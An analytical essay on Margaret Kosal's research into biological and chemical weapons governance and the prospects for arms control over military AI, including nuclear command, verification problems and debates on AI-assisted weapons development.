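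Forty-eight percent of respondents thought a state programme or terrorists could exploit a colleague's research, but only 13 percent thought so of their own. This may be because it is easier to think of one risky project in a whole field than in one's own laboratory, or because researchers judge their own work more accurately. More worryingly, between 25 and 30 percent saw no security risk in anyone's research, and 89 percent had not considered security when submitting papers for publication.

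They preferred to regulate themselves, but only about 44 percent supported a code of conduct, and a third were undecided. Fewer wanted a national advisory board (25 percent) or an ethics board to monitor publications (9 percent). More than three-quarters rejected any obligation to withhold findings that someone could misuse. Fifty-three percent were unsure whether current policies were adequate.

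Kosal and Huang concluded that governments should avoid "top-down, command-and-control" rules for research and leave scientists some room to regulate themselves. They argued that scientists would probably resist outside rules, which could also hold back useful work. Self-regulation depends on researchers noticing a risk, though, and at least a quarter of the researchers they surveyed saw none. Kosal and Huang recognised this problem and wanted to raise awareness. Respondents who had heard more about ethics at conferences were more likely to support both kinds of regulation, but people who attend those sessions may already care about the subject.

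The survey is also old. Neuroscientists interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply, so the true share who saw no risk may have been higher.

While 77 percent of respondents would accept military money for defensive research, 53 percent would refuse it for offensive research. The authors also suggested that presenting military investment as strictly defensive could bring the interests of scientists and the government together. This suggestion is more doubtful, because although it might help with recruitment, it wouldn't limit what anyone could later do with the results, and inspectors already have trouble telling biodefence from weapons work.

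Kosal returned to the division of responsibility later in 2015, in a conference talk listed by Georgia Tech. Judging by its title, the talk was about whether responsibility for preventing biological weapons was shifting from states to individual researchers. Her letter the following year supported treaties and controls on transfers, so she evidently didn't think researchers could carry that responsibility alone.

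### Cheap tools and small groups

Someone who intends harm won't follow a code of conduct, and may not need to import anything. Kosal discussed this problem in her 2020 talk, where her main example was frugal science, the design of research tools with cost as a central concern. It has produced simple paper devices that can handle small liquid samples and are useful in places without a well-equipped laboratory. Her chapter with Tennenbaum, *The Interplay Between Frugal Science and Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2021), examines the proliferation risks of technology intended for humanitarian work, disaster response and development.

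In the talk, she supported frugal science that helps the wider population but wanted people to watch for harmful uses, since more people can use a technique once it becomes cheap. She thought experts tended to focus on complex, high-impact technologies and overlook simple ones. She noted that the September 11 hijackers had used mace as well as the better-remembered box cutters. She also suggested that governments can make a threat worse by advertising it. American officials had described biological weapons as easy to make, and Al Qaeda took notice.

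Restrictions can also do harm. After insurgents in Iraq began adding chlorine to vehicle bombs, the Iraqi government restricted the chemical, which the country used mainly to disinfect drinking water. Kosal said that many people then died of cholera, while shrapnel had caused most of the casualties from the bombs. Iraq's water system was already in poor condition, so the restriction may not explain all of those deaths. Still, the case is a strong argument for working out who depends on a material before restricting it, and the same reasoning would apply to a cheap diagnostic tool.

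Low cost doesn't remove every barrier to misuse. According to the National Academies, when a participant asked whether people could learn the necessary skills from YouTube, Kosal cited Kathleen Vogel's finding that complex science remains difficult even with videos. She gave that answer in 2020, before AI systems could respond to a learner's mistakes. Kosal also opposed limits on basic research, which she called the United States' strongest economic asset. She favoured using the social sciences to identify threats earlier, but admitted that funding for this work was hard to find.

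The National Academies' 2024 study of chemical terrorism dealt with a more established danger. As vice chair, Kosal was the lead author of its chapters on identifying threats, methods for assessing government strategies and cross-cutting findings, according to her CV. She also worked with four colleagues on a shorter classified annex. The committee was concerned about insiders at chemical sites. Export controls would not stop an employee from stealing a toxic chemical and using it in the same country, because doing so requires no export licence.

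## Whether arms control can apply to artificial intelligence

Kosal has published much less on AI than on biology, and her fullest statements on it predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The clearest is *AI and Global Security Environment*, one of two essays in Zwack and Kosal's *Strategic (In)security* (2020). She wrote it for the Moscow Track II meeting of December 2019, which brought together Russian and American experts on nuclear risks. CSIS and the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, organised the meeting with support from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to Georgia Tech (2019).

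### How AI could steady or unsettle deterrence

In the essay, Kosal thought AI could affect strategic stability in several ways, some helpful and some dangerous.

Commanders receive more data from sensors and communications networks than people can process in time, and machine learning can help combine it. Kosal's example was Project Maven, the Pentagon's first attempt to use AI to find Islamic State fighters. Other software, such as a US Air Force system for assigning tasks to air, space and cyber forces, would help commanders make decisions. Better information could stabilize a crisis, because a government that can see what its rival is doing is less likely to act on a false alarm.

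AI could also make military networks more secure. Kosal cited a 2016 contest, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that cut the time needed to detect an intrusion from days to seconds. But an attacker could corrupt the data that a defender's system learns from. She also worried about sudden failures like the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms have helped cause in financial markets. Here she drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated systems with closely connected parts will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are.

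The most direct threat to deterrence would be AI that could find hidden missiles. Countries put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a first strike. If a country had software that could locate a rival's missiles from images and other signals, it might be able to destroy them. This could be destabilizing even if the country never meant to use the software that way, since its rival couldn't be sure and might, for example, build more missiles or prepare to launch them on warning, before the incoming ones had landed. Kosal noted that using AI in launch-on-warning systems could leave another nuclear state with less time to decide.

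She called all these effects "speculative" and offered her examples as "illustrative rather than predictive". Her caution was reasonable, because the effects point in opposite directions and no crisis between AI-equipped nuclear powers had yet occurred. She thought it was unresolved whether autonomous weapons would increase or decrease stability, and she noted that swarms of cooperating drones still needed advances in AI.

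The disagreement has since become more specific. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that a government might do it anyway because a leader who has handed retaliation to a machine has less chance to back down, which makes the threat easier to believe even though it also makes an accident more likely. The idea has had American supporters. Kosal's 2021 chapter on AI cited a 2019 article that called for an American "dead hand", a system that could respond to an attack if the country's leaders could not.

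### Did every American system have a human in the loop?

Kosal wrote in the 2020 essay that all operational American systems required a "human in the loop". Specialists normally use this phrase for a weapon that cannot fire until a person approves. If the weapon can fire by itself but a person can stop it, the human is "on the loop".

Her own example, missile defence on ships, counts against the claim. The Phalanx gun, which many American warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can find, track and fire at a target by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. Pentagon policy did not require a human in the loop either. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets a looser standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains in a January 2025 primer, reprinted by the Connecticut Debate Association,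 that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* points out that the directive also lets a senior official waive some of its requirements.

Kosal had a stronger case when she said that the existing systems were narrow in purpose. She expected "the calculus" to change as the military gave them more autonomy and a broader role, and part of that has happened. She had described Palantir's Maven system as a first attempt to locate fighters. The American military has since used it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify and prioritise targets in real time during operations in Iran and Venezuela, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

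Claude could affect those decisions without controlling a weapon. An officer may approve every strike and still have little time to question a list ranked by software. Jon Lindsay, a colleague of Kosal's at Georgia Tech and a former Navy intelligence officer, responded to the news by arguing that success in war usually depends on the people who use the machines. If so, a rule requiring human approval would also have to address how much time those people have and what they know about the software's mistakes.

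### Her argument for a new kind of agreement

Kosal thought an agreement on AI would have to account for private funders, commercial development, transnational corporations and a world with more than two important powers. Cold War arms control, by contrast, mostly involved two governments that owned the weapons they were discussing. She called older methods that ignored the international nature of the technology industry "not adequate". The use of Claude in combat supports her point about companies, since a treaty limited to government laboratories would not have covered it.

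Kosal thought there was "much to learn from and leverage" in the older arms control institutions, but that their history was "not necessarily predictive". The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good illustration, though she did not use it in the essay. It defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, and governments could likewise forbid certain uses of AI without listing every model. Its inspections would be harder to copy, because inspectors can check whether chemicals are missing, but duplicating a computer program removes nothing they could measure.

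Kosal accepted that verification was still both a technical and a diplomatic challenge, but concluded that the obstacles were "primarily political rather than technical". She did not explain how she had weighed the two. Her conclusion was also a change of emphasis from 2011, when she had given more weight to scope and structure than to the usual explanations for the lack of biological inspections.

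Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt her conclusion. Lin thinks countries are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear weapons because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a launch system that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. More trust between governments would make inspections easier to arrange, but the software would still be just as hard to check.

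However, rivals sometimes make promises that they can't verify. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers this evidence of a growing international consensus. Shanahan is a retired general who once led Project Maven, so he is not hostile to military AI. The two leaders agreed without inspections, presumably because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and the promise required them to give up little.

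The agreement supports Kosal's view that political interest matters most in getting governments to accept a limit. It doesn't resolve Lin's objection, because neither side can tell whether the other is keeping its word, and the bargaining advantage that Schwartz and Horowitz describe would give a government a reason to cheat. Detailed rules have also been slow to follow. In an article that Kritik Bakis reposted, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control. Lin thinks governments can reduce the danger without a treaty by favouring uses of AI that leave time for human review and that operators can isolate if something fails.

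### Which limits might work

Kosal did not say which military uses of AI an agreement should limit. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which compares successful and failed attempts to restrict earlier weapons. They concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that countries might agree to limit specific uses. Much depends on whether a weapon's military value outweighs the horror it causes. It also matters whether countries can define the limit clearly, check that others respect it and bring in everyone whose participation is needed.

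Because software is hard to inspect, Scharre and Lamberth also considered limits on things that outsiders can see, such as a weapon's size, its behaviour or the computing hardware behind it. This partly answers Lin, since inspectors could measure a drone or count a country's drones without reading any code. Such limits would help much less with nuclear command, where the most dangerous change might be a few lines of software.

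*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for distinct rules for AI-powered weapons, which it defines by what the AI does, including targeting, advising and decision-making. This definition could cover a system like Maven, which a ban on weapons that fire by themselves would not. But a broader definition is also likely to include more ordinary military software, which will make armed forces less willing to accept it.

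Other writers doubt that arms control is the right model. Anna Péczeli, who studies nuclear policy and emerging technologies, favours managing the competition in AI rather than limiting the technology's development. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the comparison several AI executives have made between AI and nuclear technology. They were responding in part to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI. Kosal would probably share some of their doubts because she distrusts the nuclear model in biology, though she has been more willing to borrow from existing treaties.

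*AI, Geopolitics, and National Security* describes governments as already moving from traditional arms control towards export controls, technical standards and voluntary commitments, because AI capability is hard to measure or verify. These measures have the advantage of involving companies, as Kosal wanted. But they do not replace an agreement on military use, because a company can abandon a voluntary commitment when its interests change, and controls on chips do not restrict what an army may do with the chips it already has.

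### Her case for informal talks

If the obstacles are political, it makes sense to start with people who can talk before their governments are ready to negotiate. Kosal called the Track II work of nuclear physicists and other scientists during the Cold War "legendary" and thought governments had underused Track II talks since then. She found this ironic, because technology had spread scientific knowledge around the world faster than ever.

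She said science diplomacy can fail because the participants have nothing relevant to say, lack a strategy, or aren't invited to take part. She thought that active research scientists and traditional diplomats were often not the best people to explain why science matters to foreign policy, and she wanted more people who could work in both fields. Her own career fits that description, so she had some interest in the conclusion. But the point is also practical, because a diplomat who doesn't know how easily an engineer can change a program may negotiate a limit that nobody can check.

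Peter Zwack, a retired American general who wrote the companion essay, had seen regular contact between the two countries stop. Arms control treaties had brought their diplomats, scientists and soldiers together almost every day, and those meetings ended when the treaties did. He wanted defence ministers and senior officers to start meeting again, and asked whether credible arms control for AI was possible between countries that distrusted each other.

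Neither essay gives an example of Track II talks producing a limit on AI, and the Moscow meeting was too early to provide one. By August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz described the arms control agreements of earlier decades as having collapsed. Informal talks may preserve knowledge and personal relationships at such a time, but they cannot make a government want an agreement.

A joint project might achieve more than a general discussion. Stephen Herzog has proposed that the United States and China spend six months testing whether AI can help protect civilian nuclear materials from theft and sabotage, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where he works. Neither country would have to reveal how it uses AI in its weapons. More companies are also taking part in these discussions. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, describes a July panel discussion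 of AI in nuclear weapon systems that included arms control specialists, Nobel laureates and a representative of OpenAI.

### Hype and "Slaughterbots"

Kosal thought much of the concern about AI weapons rested on worst-case scenarios, some of them close to "Hollywood-like fantasy". Such scenarios easily attract media attention and can then drive policy. Her main example was *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film from 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wanted a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. In the film, as Longreads describes it, a palm-sized drone uses facial recognition to find a mannequin, dives at it and blows a hole in its forehead with three grams of explosive.

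In 2020, Kosal gave the film one sentence and a footnote citing Scharre's reply, *Why You Shouldn't Fear Slaughterbots*. Scharre mainly objected to the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce such weapons, fail to develop defences and let terrorists obtain them in large numbers. The film's supporters published a rebuttal, which Kosal cited in 2021. Her brief criticism doesn't separate the plausible parts of the film from the doubtful ones, even though an advocate can exaggerate how soon a weapon will arrive and still be right that no treaty covers it.

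The Future of Life Institute has also funded two less dramatic reports from the Federation of American Scientists, both published in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* summarises a roundtable on applying the lessons of the nuclear age to AI. *Converging Risks* takes seriously both the view that AI is a normal technology that people will adopt unevenly and the view that it could become an autonomous power. It gives less space to the idea that AI is a "mirage", but includes it as a caution against hype about particular applications.

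Kosal also warned against exaggerating what AI can do for governments. A 2017 study had suggested that AI surveillance could end guerrilla warfare. In response, she cited protesters in Hong Kong, who wore masks, dazzled cameras with lasers and wrapped themselves in foil blankets to hide their body heat. These tricks show that people adapt, though evading a camera for an evening is much easier than hiding an insurgency for years. She also raised the problem of bias. Researchers had found that algorithms for choosing chemical reaction conditions reproduced the habits of the chemists whose data they were trained on, and she expected similar problems where AI assisted with more serious decisions.

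She returned to these themes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2021 book on proliferation that she edited, and examined how politics, rhetoric and security interact in AI research. She observed that politicians everywhere accepted AI's military importance without dispute, and argued that scholars needed to investigate it more. Her references include Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

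### Does AI already make these weapons easier to build?

Kosal's paper on AI, hype and weapons proliferation was under review at The Nonproliferation Review in May 2024, and it is unclear whether the journal accepted it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which publishes the journal, has since announced a special issue on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

In spring 2024, according to her CV, Kosal was one of four American experts in chemical and biological security who reviewed an exercise testing language models on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The exercise followed President Biden's executive order on AI, and its report went to the National Security Council. Her CV doesn't include the findings, so we can't infer from her participation how dangerous she thought the models were.

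Later researchers disagree about the danger, largely because they disagree about how much of a barrier skill is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments have relied too heavily on the barrier of tacit knowledge that Kathleen Vogel and others describe. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They argue that language models can describe many of the elements of success in words. The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry alone, but weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and a failed step can be harder to diagnose.

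*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* takes the opposite view. It finds that analysts overrate written knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of joining every stage of development into a lasting programme. It therefore recommends making it harder to acquire expertise and combine the stages, rather than regulating each new technology by default. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), by Bajema and Zarka, falls between the two. It predicts that AI will make biological weapons work more efficient without removing the existing obstacles, and will bring gradual improvements in chemical weapons.

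An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that the threat of AI-assisted bioterrorism is more than politicised hype because the warnings come from AI industry leaders, not from politicians. This isn't very convincing by itself. AI executives know what their models can do, but they also benefit when people believe their products are powerful. Results from tests that outsiders can examine would be better evidence than either group's warnings.

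AI could also make attacks harder to investigate. Kosal warned in 2020 that fake videos could spread false stories and let leaders deny real events, especially in countries with weak institutions. The University of Sussex's *Calming the storm* raises a similar concern that manipulated media could obscure the truth in chemical and biological weapons investigations. Such manipulation requires no advance in weapons science, and it threatens the credible attribution that Kosal considers essential to deterrence. The Sussex researchers also found that many experts' worries about AI were either very general or limited to very specific scenarios.

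Governments can act before the argument about skill is settled. Hersman and Nelson, writing in TIME in February 2026, proposed partnerships in which people with security clearances would combine government intelligence with companies' data on suspicious users. At present, companies can see worrying behaviour that intelligence agencies cannot, but they don't know what the agencies know. The partnerships would raise privacy questions, but they would not interfere with ordinary research, and they would include the companies that Kosal said any regime must consider.

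Officials who concentrate on AI may neglect weapons that already exist. According to an article in War on the Rocks, exaggerated ideas about future threats have displaced sound analysis while the government has cut staff and forums that dealt with unconventional weapons. The Pentagon disbanded its Threat Reduction Advisory Committee in 2019, for example, and the annual symposia that US Strategic Command had hosted since 2008 ended in 2017. Rebuilding that expertise would help officials judge new claims about AI, and it would still be useful if the next attack used a simple weapon such as chlorine.
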